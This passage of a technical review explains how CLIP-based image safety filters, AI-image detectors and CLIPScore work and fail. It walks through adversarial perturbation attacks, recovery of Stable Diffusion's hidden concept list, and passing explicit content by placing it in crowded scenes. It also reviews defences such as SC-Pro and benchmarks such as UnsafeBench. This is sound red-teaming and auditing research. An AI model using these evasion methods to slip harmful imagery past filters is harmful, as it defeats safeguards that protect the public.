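# Evading CLIP-based safety filters, image detectors and evaluation metrics

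## How CLIP embeddings are used to judge images

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the networks are trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. OpenAI published the trained weights, so anyone could build on the image network, and many people did. Content filters, detectors of AI-generated pictures, scoring tools for captions and image generators, and software that sorts web images into training sets often use CLIP embeddings, and many of them use no other information about the image.

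A CLIP-based judge is any system that classifies or scores an image using its CLIP embedding. Such judges are easy to build and work well on most ordinary pictures, but someone who knows how the embedding responds to each pixel can often reverse their decisions with small changes to the image. They also misjudge some pictures that nobody has altered. These failures stem from how CLIP learns, how little processing the judge adds to the embedding, and how the effects of small changes add up across many pixels.

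### Matching images to captions

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms, taken largely from English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term.

Training uses batches of N image-text pairs. The two networks produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the training software computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. N of the combinations are real pairs and the other N² − N are mismatches. The training objective rewards high similarity for the real pairs and low similarity for the mismatches.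 In effect, the networks learn to match each image to its caption among the N captions in the batch, and each caption to its image among the N images. The only supervision is the text people wrote next to their pictures, with no added category labels such as "dog" or "weapon".

CLIP's training lets a piece of text represent a visual concept. Each time a caption mentions a dog, training pulls the caption's embedding towards that of its paired photo and away from those of the other photos in the batch. The embedding of "a photo of a dog" ends up closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of cars, without anyone training a dog classifier. Radford and colleagues used this to sort images into categories. They embedded one short description per category, compared the image with each, and picked the category with the highest cosine similarity. The text network thus supplies the weights of a linear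 classifier. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, the method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train that network.

CLIP learns from captions, so two images have similar embeddings if people tend to write similar things about them. People usually do so because the images show similar things, but not always.

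### Getting a verdict from an embedding

Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x. The simplest judge is a cosine threshold. A developer chooses some concepts, embeds a phrase for each, stores the resulting vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, and blocks the image if

cos(φ(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ for any i,

where τᵢ is the threshold for concept i. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the company Stability AI released to the public in 2022, came with a safety filter of this kind. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from its source code that it compares each generated image with 17 stored vectors, all of which turned out to stand for sexual content, and blacks out the image if any cosine is too high.

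A linear probe learns its concept from examples. The developer leaves CLIP frozen, gathers labelled images, and trains a single layer on the embeddings:

s(x) = w·φ(x) + b.

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. The image counts as positive if s(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) built a detector of AI-generated images this way, using a CLIP version whose embeddings have 768 numbers. They left CLIP unchanged because an earlier detector, trained end to end on images from one GAN (generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator), had learned to spot the traces GANs leave and treated everything else as real. That detector caught only 3 to 5% of the images from three newer generators. The linear probe, trained on images from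 the same GAN, raised accuracy on unseen newer generators by about 23 percentage points.

The remaining form is an image-text score, in which the concept changes with every image. The best known is CLIPScore, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed for grading the captions that software writes for photographs:

CLIPScore(x, t) = 2.5 × max(cos(φ(x), ψ(t)), 0),

where ψ(t) is the embedding of the text t. The factor 2.5 is there for convenience. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and the values they did see ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, so the multiplication stretches them over the range from 0 to 1. Older metrics compare a caption with several that people have written for the same photo. CLIPScore needs none of those, and it still agreed better with human raters. On a collection of 17,000 expert ratings its rank correlation with the experts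 was 0.512, against 0.501 for the best older metric, which had four or five human captions to work from. That is a narrow win, but a metric that does without human captions is far cheaper to run.

CLIP-based filters, detectors and metrics work in similar ways. Each computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding φ(x), which is first scaled to length 1 if the method uses cosine similarity. The weights come from a stored phrase, labelled examples or the caption being tested. All the difficult processing happens inside φ, and an attacker who can control φ(x) can control the result.

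### Attacks and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter a model's output. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means each red, green and blue value can change by up to 8.

Most experiments in this field compute perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient of a score, which gives how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. It then nudges every pixel value in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs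 ended at very similar levels of damage. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The result doesn't prove this, since a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The damage an attack does depends on what the attacker knows. A threat model states what is assumed about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that without one, a claim that a defence works is often impossible to refute. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the judge's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have those weights, so they compute the perturbation on other models, called surrogates, and hope that it also works on the judge.

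The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of perturbed images that a classifier still judges correctly. It depends heavily on the threat model. On small photographs in ten categories, one network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack had a robust accuracy of 46% against a white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. Quoting only the second figure would make the network look much safer than it is.

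Accuracy also depends on where the developer sets the threshold, so studies of detectors often report AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive (a generated image, say) above a random negative (a real one). A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even a working detector can have an AUROC near 0 when images are perturbed to fool it. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, perturbed both real and generated images, each towards the wrong answer. An AUROC of 0 in that test means that every perturbed generated image scored below every perturbed real one. Inverting the detector's scores would not fix this, because the detector still ranks unperturbed images correctly.

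AUROC can mislead because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use in practice. If a platform receives a million harmless images a day, a 1% false positive rate means wrongly blocking 10,000 of them. Its operators need to know the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of bad images the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only, say, 1% of harmless ones. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on this measure.

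### Why a computed change does so much more than noise

Changing each pixel by a few steps can matter, mostly because the small effects add up, even though cameras and file compression make similar changes all the time.

Let gᵢ be the rate at which a judge's score changes with pixel value i, and let δᵢ be the change to that value. For small changes the score moves by about

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

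where d is the number of pixel values. The attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε. The best choice is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, because then every term pushes the score the same way. The total shift is

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|).

Now let a coin toss decide between +ε and −ε at each pixel value. The changes are exactly as large as before, but half of them push the score up and half push it down, so most of the effect cancels. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

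ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²).

Several common versions of CLIP take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. If all the gradients have the same size g, the computed change shifts the score by 150,528 × εg and the noise shifts it by √150,528 × εg, so the computed change has about 388 times the effect.

Suppose that noise of a certain size moves an image's cosine with some concept by 0.001, which would hardly ever change a verdict. A computed perturbation of the same size would move it 388 times as much, or by 0.388, which is nearly the whole range that Hessel and colleagues observed in practice. The real shift would differ because a straight-line approximation is inaccurate over such a distance, but the attacker rarely needs a shift nearly that large. The ratio of 388 also assumes gradients of equal size, which is the attacker's best case. It drops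 to about 310 if the gradients follow a bell curve, and to 39 if only 1% of the pixel values have any influence.

The argument goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which tiny changes to many inputs can add up. Many researchers at the time suspected the opposite, that the cause was extreme nonlinearity. In one control experiment, training with random noise gave little protection. An ordinary network misclassified 89% of the paper's adversarial images of handwritten digits, while a network of the same type trained with random noise of the same size added to every pixel still misclassified 86%.

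Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the calculation for linear scores largely carries over to deep networks, with one correction. Designers give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, which keeps the effect of random noise about constant as images grow. The effect of an aligned perturbation then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, whereas the 2014 paper predicted growth in direct proportion. The researchers proved this for a common type of untrained network, including convolutional ones, and found the same pattern in experiments after training. Most of these judges use CLIP versions that are vision transformers, which the proof doesn't cover, so the evidence for them has to come from measurement.

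Other work finds the same square root when measuring how large a change must be to flip a verdict. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers are about √d times more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to nonlinear classifiers, provided that the boundary between "yes" and "no" is not too curved. They also considered an attacker who can use only a randomly chosen 1% of all directions in which an image could change. The smallest change that works for this attacker is only about ten times as large as the smallest that works without the restriction.

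Transfer attacks are possible because even partial knowledge of the target model's gradient can produce a large effect. Suppose a surrogate model's gradient has the correct sign at only 55% of the pixel values. If the gradients are of equal size, the 55% that help outweigh the 45% that hurt by a tenth of the total. The attack then has about 39 times the effect of noise, compared with 388 times if every sign were correct.

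Eddoubi and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-generated images, three of them built on CLIP, under several limits on how much the image could be changed. Random noise lowered the average AUROC by 9.8 to 15.9% of its original value. Perturbations within the same limits, computed only on the other six detectors, lowered it by 64.8 to 86.8%. A developer who tests a detector only against random noise therefore learns very little about how well it will withstand an attack.

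### Failures without an attacker

Computing an adversarial perturbation requires an attacker with access to the model's gradients or a decent surrogate, but judges also fail on unaltered images. Rando and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's filter repeatedly blocked harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, while it let through every picture they made with Joe Biden's name in the same request. CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the filter's forbidden concepts. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a test of image safety classifiers, traced other errors to the look of AI-generated images, such as an artistic style or several pictures arranged in a grid. These errors come from the embedding's associations or the developer's training examples, so making the judge less sensitive to tiny pixel changes would not fix them.

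A score can also become unreliable when people optimise for it, even if they aren't trying to manipulate it. Suppose a developer trains an image generator to raise its CLIPScore, or makes a hundred pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. At first the pictures may well improve along with the score. But once the easy improvements run out, the easiest further gains may come from features that raise the cosine similarity without appealing to human viewers. This is mathematically close to optimising a perturbation, except that no budget keeps the result near an original image. Optimising for metrics was already normal in captioning when CLIPScore appeared. One of the caption generators in the experiments of Hessel and colleagues had been trained to maximise CIDEr, an older metric.

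Each of these failures needs its own test. Testing on a large and varied sample of ordinary images will expose misreadings but reveal almost nothing about the effect of perturbations. A PGD attack shows how far a perturbation of limited size can move a score, but it does not show whether the score still tracks human judgement after weeks of optimizing a generator for it.

### One encoder behind many judges

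Qu and colleagues examined five widely used image safety classifiers that predate large models that can discuss images in text. Four of the five use CLIP, and two of those are linear probes. LAION, which publishes large web-image datasets for training AI models, has used two of the four to flag unsafe images in its data. Because the AI-image detectors and CLIPScore also use CLIP, a large part of automated image judging depends on one family of networks.

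The gradient of a linear probe's score with respect to a pixel is found by multiplying the pixel's effect on each number in the embedding by the probe's weight for that number and adding the results. The pixel's effect on the embedding does not depend on the probe, so the gradients of two probes on the same encoder differ only because of their weights. A perturbation that moves the embedding a long way will therefore change both scores unless one probe's weights give that direction no effect on its score. Because CLIP is public, an attacker facing a secret probe on a known CLIP version already has the entire network underneath it and lacks only the probe's 768 weights and one constant.

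Differences between encoders limit this argument. Radford's team trained eight image encoders of different sizes, and Hessel and colleagues used a smaller one than Ojha and colleagues did. Those two encoders share training data and a training method but no weights, so a perturbation made for one may not work on the other. Retraining an encoder for a new task also makes it differ from the public copy. Whether attacks carry over in such cases has to be tested. In experiments by Eddoubi and colleagues, perturbations computed on one CLIP-based detector carried over strongly to the other two but barely affected two detectors built on convolutional networks.

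## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a filter made up of a CLIP image encoder and a short list of cosine similarity thresholds. Its code is public and simple, so anyone can trace a wrong result to the step that caused it.

### From picture to verdict

The checker judges finished pictures and ignores the prompt, the text from which Stable Diffusion generates an image. Hugging Face (2023), a company that hosts AI models, distributes the code as part of Diffusers, its library of image generators. The check has four steps:

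1. CLIP's image network turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The software computes the cosine of this embedding with three "special care" vectors. If any of these cosines exceeds its own threshold, the software sets an adjustment of 0.01. Otherwise the adjustment stays at zero.
3. The software computes the cosine of the embedding with each of 17 concept vectors, subtracts that concept's threshold and adds the adjustment.
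4. If any of the 17 results is above zero, the picture counts as unsafe and the user gets a black image instead.

In effect, a special-care match lowers every concept's threshold by 0.01.

The special-care concepts all refer to children. Most pictures of children are harmless, so a match blocks nothing by itself and only makes the checker stricter about the 17 concepts. (The pseudocode in the audit by Rando and colleagues has this adjustment the wrong way round, though their main text describes it correctly.)

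The 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so the adjustment lowers each by about 5%. CLIP's cosines between images and texts rarely exceed 0.4, so a threshold of 0.20, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees between the two vectors, is not as low as it may look. In such a narrow range, a difference in the second decimal place can decide whether a user sees the picture.

In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor to Stable Diffusion's documentation, described these thresholds as hand-engineered. They were not trained on examples. Developers can raise the starting adjustment, which shifts all 17 thresholds together. According to a comment in the code, this makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images.

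### What the concepts covered

The developers published only the embeddings of the concepts. Rando and colleagues recovered most of the underlying words by guessing. CLIP's text network is public, so they could embed a long list of candidate words and compute the cosine similarity between each one and the published embeddings. A similarity of 1 meant they had found the right text. The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

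The method resembles an attack on a file of hashed passwords, but it is easier because CLIP gives related words similar embeddings. A near miss produces a high cosine, which helps the attacker choose the next guess, whereas in a good password system a near miss looks the same as any other wrong guess. The team recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had cosines of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored vectors. After they released the paper, someone pointed them to a little-known LAION repository with the list in plain text, which confirmed that the method had worked.

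All 17 concepts were sexual and none covered violence or gore, so the violent pictures that the team generated as a test passed the filter. Even a perfect image encoder would not have helped, because the checker had no violent concepts to compare a picture with. An application developer who assumed from the name "safety checker" that it also blocked violence would have had little reason to add a separate filter.

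Rando and colleagues established for certain which concepts were on the safety checker's list. Their tests on generated pictures were examples rather than a full survey, so the results don't give an overall error rate.

### Why crowded scenes score lower

The list had gaps, and the checker was also unreliable on the sexual content it was meant to catch. Rando and colleagues found that explicit content was more likely to pass when it was only one part of a detailed scene. In one of their tests, about half of such pictures passed.

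The reason is that CLIP gives each picture a single embedding, however much the picture contains. Take an invented example. A picture that shows only some forbidden concept has a cosine of 0.28 with that concept's vector, and the threshold is 0.20, so the checker blocks it. A second picture shows the same thing in the middle of unrelated scenery. Suppose its embedding is an equal mixture of two themes at right angles to each other, and that the scenery has a cosine of zero with the concept. Adding two vectors of length 1 at right angles gives a vector of length √2. Cosine similarity scales that back to length 1, which divides the concept's contribution by √2:

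0.28 / √2 ≈ 0.198.

The second picture falls just below the threshold and passes, although the offending part is exactly as explicit as before.

Real embeddings don't fit this calculation exactly. If the scenery had a cosine of 0.05 with the concept, the mixture would score (0.28 + 0.05) / √2, or about 0.233, and the checker would block it. So extra content doesn't guarantee a pass, and the outcome depends on the particular picture. But the checker still differs from a human moderator, who judges a picture by its worst part, because the cosine behaves more like an average over everything in the picture.

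Rando and colleagues suggested several improvements but didn't test them. One was to cut each picture into its components and check them one by one. That would remove much of the averaging, but it would also require many more checks, each of which could block something harmless. They also suggested retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight in the embedding, and filtering prompts as well as pictures, as OpenAI did with its generator DALL·E.

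### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit from one prompt, changing only the random seed, and the checker blocked 8 of them. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

With only 15 pictures, the true rate for this request could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The contrast with the other names is still hard to attribute to chance, and it rules out the explanation that the checker simply blocks bare skin or swimwear. Every blocked picture that the team printed exceeded the threshold for the same concept, and some also exceeded the thresholds for two others.

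The team did not establish where the association came from. One possibility is that pictures of Trump in CLIP's training data often came with crude jokes or content warnings. Swimwear might bring any picture fairly close to the threshold, and his face might then add the remaining hundredth or two. The filter could treat him differently without anyone writing a rule about him. Rando and colleagues considered this a matter of fairness, because the checker blocked pictures of him that broke no rule but allowed equivalent pictures of other people.

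Some abstract images that an artist had posted on Twitter also triggered the checker. They matched both a special-care concept and a sexual one.

Users had no good way to find out why the filter had blocked an image. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) described asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black square, with a message about potentially unsuitable content and a suggestion to try a different prompt or random seed. The message didn't include the concept that triggered the filter or its score, though the code computes both. Even with experience in content moderation, Boykis could only guess that the image's embedding was too close to one of the 17 vectors.

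The checker's false positive rate depends on the pictures tested and on what counts as a mistake. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) did not use the checker as a measuring tool because its false positive rate was high. But that study counted sexual content as inappropriate only if it showed genitalia, and allowed other provocative pictures. A filter meant to block milder nudity too would be counted as making many errors by that standard.

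### The dispute over the hidden list

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. In proposed text for the documentation, natolambert wrote that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers said they had wanted to spare users from reading explicit words.

Preventing reverse-engineering was a poor reason to keep the word list secret. Recovering the words took a minute of computing, and an attacker didn't need them. Anyone with the code already had the stored vectors and the image network, which are all a white-box attack requires. An attacker could also exploit the weakness with crowded scenes without knowing the list, and anyone running the software on their own computer could remove the check.

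Sparing users from explicit words is a more reasonable aim, and Rando and colleagues accepted it as valid, but they thought the disadvantages of secrecy were greater. They relied on an old principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. They argued that open documentation would let outsiders find weaknesses and help repair them, and let developers work out which other filters their applications needed. Secrecy also makes a filter easier to abuse, because someone could censor political or other concepts by adding them to a hidden list. Rando and colleagues made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had described DALL·E's filter in general terms without saying exactly what it blocked.

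The two aims don't really conflict. The developers could have written that the filter covers sexual content but not violence, and put the full list behind a warning. That would have given application developers the most important fact without exposing them to any offensive words.

The checker also had no model card, the standard summary of what a model is for and how well it works, at the time of the audit. It has one now, but in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* the entries for training data, testing data and metrics all read "More information needed". CompVis is the German research group that helped create Stable Diffusion.

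The release schedule left little time for outside testing. Stability AI announced a restricted release for researchers in August 2022 and opened the model to the public 12 days later. The filter was added to the code only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues recommended longer staged releases, a public record of known failures and a dedicated contact for reporting new ones. They also expected that removing sexual images from the training data would prevent more misuse than any output filter.

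### Checking whether a verdict is stable

Later work also defeated the checker with computed perturbations. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that exploits the fragility of these attacks. An attacker searches for an input that yields an unsafe picture with a score just under the threshold. Slightly different inputs tend to yield similar pictures, and the checker catches many of those.

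SC-Pro therefore tests slight variations of a request as well as the request itself. It converts the prompt into an embedding, makes 15 slightly altered copies, and generates a picture from each of the 16 versions. The ordinary checker then examines all 16 pictures, and SC-Pro blocks the request if too few pass. The method needs no training and works with any checker that gives a yes-or-no answer. Park and colleagues tried choosing the altered copies at random points a fixed distance from the original ("spherical") and along a circle that passes through it ("circular"). The method can also alter the random noise from which generation starts or, if the user has supplied a picture to edit, that picture's embedding.

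They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 requests of each kind. The table gives the share that passed the built-in checker alone, the checker with spherical SC-Pro, and a version of SC-Pro that needs less compute because it uses a faster generator.

| Requests | Checker alone | With SC-Pro | With the cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 98.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| Prompts from one automated attack | 67.3% | 18.7% | 32.5% |
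| Prompts from another automated attack | 30.3% | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Sexual prompts written by people | 48.7% | 12.3% | 54.8% |

SC-Pro stopped most of the attacks that had passed the checker alone, but it also blocked 11.3% of harmless requests, up from 1.3%. On a real service, that increase could outweigh the benefit. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were attacks of the kind in the table's second row, the checker alone would stop 33 of them and wrongly block 132 harmless requests. With SC-Pro, it would stop 81 and wrongly block 1,122, which is about 20 more harmless requests blocked for each additional attack stopped.

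These rates also don't show how much of the gain comes from testing stability. Checking 16 pictures instead of one can make the whole system stricter, but so can lowering the checker's thresholds, which takes no extra computation. A fair comparison would lower the thresholds until the plain checker also blocked 11.3% of harmless requests, then count the attacks it stopped. Park and colleagues compared SC-Pro only with the checker at its normal settings.

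The measurements have two smaller problems. First, the pass rate counts every picture that gets through, including any that an attack prompt failed to make unsafe. Park and colleagues acknowledged that some pictures were too poor to judge. Second, their appendix describes the harmless prompts as captions with an "NSFW" (not safe for work) score above 0.99 out of 1. A score that high would mean the captions were unsafe, so the description is probably a mistake, but it makes the false positive rates harder to interpret.

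How many harmless pictures SC-Pro wrongly blocks depends heavily on the underlying checker. When Park and colleagues combined SC-Pro with another classifier, MHSC, the pass rate for harmless requests fell only from 98.8 to 97.5%. The pass rate for the attack in the second row fell from 63.0 to 38.7%, so SC-Pro caught less than with the original checker but added far fewer wrong blocks. Results were also weaker on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, where SC-Pro with the original checker still let through 45.5% of the prompts from the same attack, down from 69.0%.

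For image editing, the attack altered both the prompt and the input image. The checker alone passed 79.2% of these attempts. SC-Pro's circular method reduced that to 8.2%, but it also reduced the pass rate for harmless edits from 97.8% to 86.9%. The test had only 61 examples of each kind, so 8.2% is five images.

The full check, which generates 16 pictures for every request, took 65.27 seconds on the graphics processor that Park and colleagues used. Their faster version takes 2.48 seconds because it produces the test pictures with a generator that needs only one step per picture. But when combined with the original checker, it let through 54.8% of the human-written prompts, compared with 48.7% for the checker alone. The one-step generator doesn't draw quite the same pictures as the full model, so its output can look harmless when the picture the user receives is not.

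An option that needs even less computing is to generate one picture, add random noise to it several times and check the noisy copies. This lowered the pass rate for the attack in the second row to 37.0%. The full method lowered it much further, to 18.7%, but checking noisy copies achieved a large part of that improvement with very little computing.

Park and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and searched for prompts that would survive it. This raised the pass rate against spherical SC-Pro from 18.3% to 59.8%, close to the 67.3% that the ordinary attack achieved with no defence. They still described SC-Pro as effective under this attack and pointed out that finding 200 such prompts took seven days on one graphics processor. That is about 50 minutes per prompt, which would hinder a casual user much more than a determined attacker. The same strategy failed for image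 editing, where the adapted attacks did worse than the ordinary ones even against the undefended checker, but this may only mean that the search had not converged.

SC-Pro works only for someone who runs the generator. A social network that receives a finished picture has no prompt to vary. The method also has the same gaps as the checker it relies on. The original checker does not cover violence, so running it 16 times on a violent picture will not make it detect the violence.

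### Where the checker survives and what newer generators use

The checker is still distributed with Stable Diffusion, the model it was made for. In July 2025, Hugging Face's *Text-to-image* documentation still listed it as a component of the original Stable Diffusion pipeline, required by default. OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, a conversion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its maintainers updated in 2025, also includes a folder for it. Hugging Face was still maintaining Stable Diffusion in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which lists that work alongside support for much newer models.

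Later versions of Stable Diffusion did not automatically include the checker. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, users exchanged code for loading it manually. A reply in *SDXL Safety Checker* confirmed that the SDXL pipeline in Diffusers does not include it. Schramowski's Safe Latent Diffusion, an early alternative, steers the model away from unwanted content, including violence and nudity, while it generates the image. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documentation, the company no longer tests that code or accepts changes to it.

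Developers of newer generators combine several safeguards. In *Stable Safety*, Stability AI says it removes unsafe images from the training data of models it develops without partners, and filters both prompts and images on its own hosted services. Rando and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2022.

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, goes further. Its image editor *FLUX.1 Kontext dev* comes with a filter named PixtralContentFilter, apparently after Pixtral, a model from the French company Mistral that interprets images and answers in text. For *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company filtered the training data, then trained the finished model further to suppress certain content. Anyone can download the model, but the licence requires users to run filters or review the output by hand. On its paid service, the company also uses filters from Microsoft and from Hive, a content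 moderation firm. The filters on its hosted services cover violence and gore, according to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026).

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts, and human reviewers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models produced forbidden content less than a tenth as often as other popular downloadable models, and extra training had cut such failures by 77 to 98%. The tests covered only sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. They did not measure how the models behave after someone retrains them to undo the safeguards, a serious omission for models that anyone can download.

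Ideogram's *Safety* document for its Ideogram 4 generator describes a similar arrangement. The company filters the training data, and the published code sends each prompt and each finished picture to Hive for approval. A user who doesn't set up the connection to Hive gets no screening, though Ideogram doesn't support running the model this way. False positives are still common enough that hosting companies plan for them. Replicate, which runs SDXL and FLUX for its customers, warns that its safety checker can flag harmless pictures and lets customers who connect their own software switch it off.

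These companies' documents don't identify the image encoder behind Hive's or Microsoft's filters, so those filters may or may not use CLIP. Rando and colleagues could find out what Stable Diffusion's checker covered because they had its code and stored vectors. An outside auditor of a service such as Hive's can only submit images and record the results.

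## Unsafe-image classifiers built on CLIP features

Stable Diffusion's checker compares each picture with phrases that its developers picked by hand. Other CLIP-based filters learn what to flag from labelled pictures. Three are widely used: Q16, MultiHeaded and an NSFW detector from LAION, the dataset publisher. Researchers also often use such classifiers to judge whether a method for making image generators safer has worked. In UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues tested all three classifiers on about 10,000 unaltered pictures, then attacked the classifiers with computed perturbations.

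### How the classifiers reach a verdict

Q16 is named after question 16 of a questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built the classifier in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* to help dataset creators answer this question. They started with two sentences, one saying that an image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative, and embedded both with CLIP's text network. They then kept CLIP frozen and adjusted the two embeddings directly to sort a set of labelled images as well as possible, so the final embeddings need not match any sentence.

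Q16 flags an image if its embedding has a higher cosine with the negative vector z₋ than with the positive vector z₊. Once all the vectors have length 1, the condition is

φ(x)·(z₋ − z₊) > 0.

This is a linear probe without the constant term, even though its developers started from text.

The labelled images came from a psychology dataset, the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), in which 2,716 people rated 2,941 images from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 worst-rated images as inappropriate and the 712 best-rated as acceptable. The most accurate version of Q16 classified 96.3% of held-out images correctly, and 60 training images were enough to exceed 90%. But they left out images with middling ratings, which are the hardest to classify and which any filter on the open web will constantly have to handle.

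Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million ImageNet images, or about 3%. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, which few people would want to remove from an object-recognition dataset. It also found misogynistic images that an earlier manual survey had missed. Schramowski and colleagues advised having people review the flagged images before deleting any, because the classifier may mostly reflect the moral views of the people who rated its training images.

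Several of the researchers who later made UnsafeBench built MultiHeaded, which puts five linear probes on one CLIP embedding, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. They trained it on 800 AI-generated images. LAION's NSFW detector detects nudity and sexual content. Qu and colleagues list it as a linear probe in their overview, but in their appendix they describe its last stage as a multilayer perceptron, a small stack of layers that can draw a curved boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". This makes little difference to a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients through several layers as easily as through one.

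LAION has run Q16 and its own detector over web datasets with up to 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Researchers have used MultiHeaded to estimate how many unsafe images such datasets contain. They often combine Q16 with NudeNet, a nudity classifier that does not use CLIP, to measure how often image generators produce unsafe images. An image counts as unsafe if either classifier flags it.

### The benchmark and its labels

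Qu and colleagues took 11 categories of unsafe content from OpenAI's policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. They used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B for real images and Lexica, an online gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion, for AI-generated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each of the 12,932 results and consulted a third when they disagreed. They discarded 2,786 pictures that they could not classify, such as blurry ones, which left 4,048 unsafe and 6,098 safe images.

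The annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, a moderate value on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they used the labels in about the same proportions as the final dataset, any two of them chose the same label for roughly two-thirds of the pictures. Some of the disagreement was about which pictures to discard, which does no harm later. The rest makes any score on this benchmark less meaningful, because a classifier marked wrong on a borderline picture may agree with the annotator who was outvoted.

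The benchmark scores classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). F1 is easy to misread because a useless classifier can get a respectable score. Since 40% of the benchmark's images are unsafe, a classifier that flagged every image would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57.

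Besides four CLIP-based classifiers and NudeNet, Qu and colleagues tested three vision-language models (language models that also accept images): OpenAI's GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The team asked each model about every image using three differently worded prompts, used a smaller language model to sort the replies into "safe" and "unsafe", and took the majority. Over all 11 categories, GPT-4V scored 0.709, while LLaVA scored 0.549 and InstructBLIP 0.559, both slightly worse than flagging everything. GPT-4V's F1 depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 0.61 with the shortest prompt to 0.71 with the longest. GPT-4V also cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images, which helps explain why researchers kept using small CLIP-based classifiers.

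### Real pictures and generated ones

The table gives F1 scores for two of the categories. A dash means Qu and colleagues judged that the classifier was not built to detect that category.

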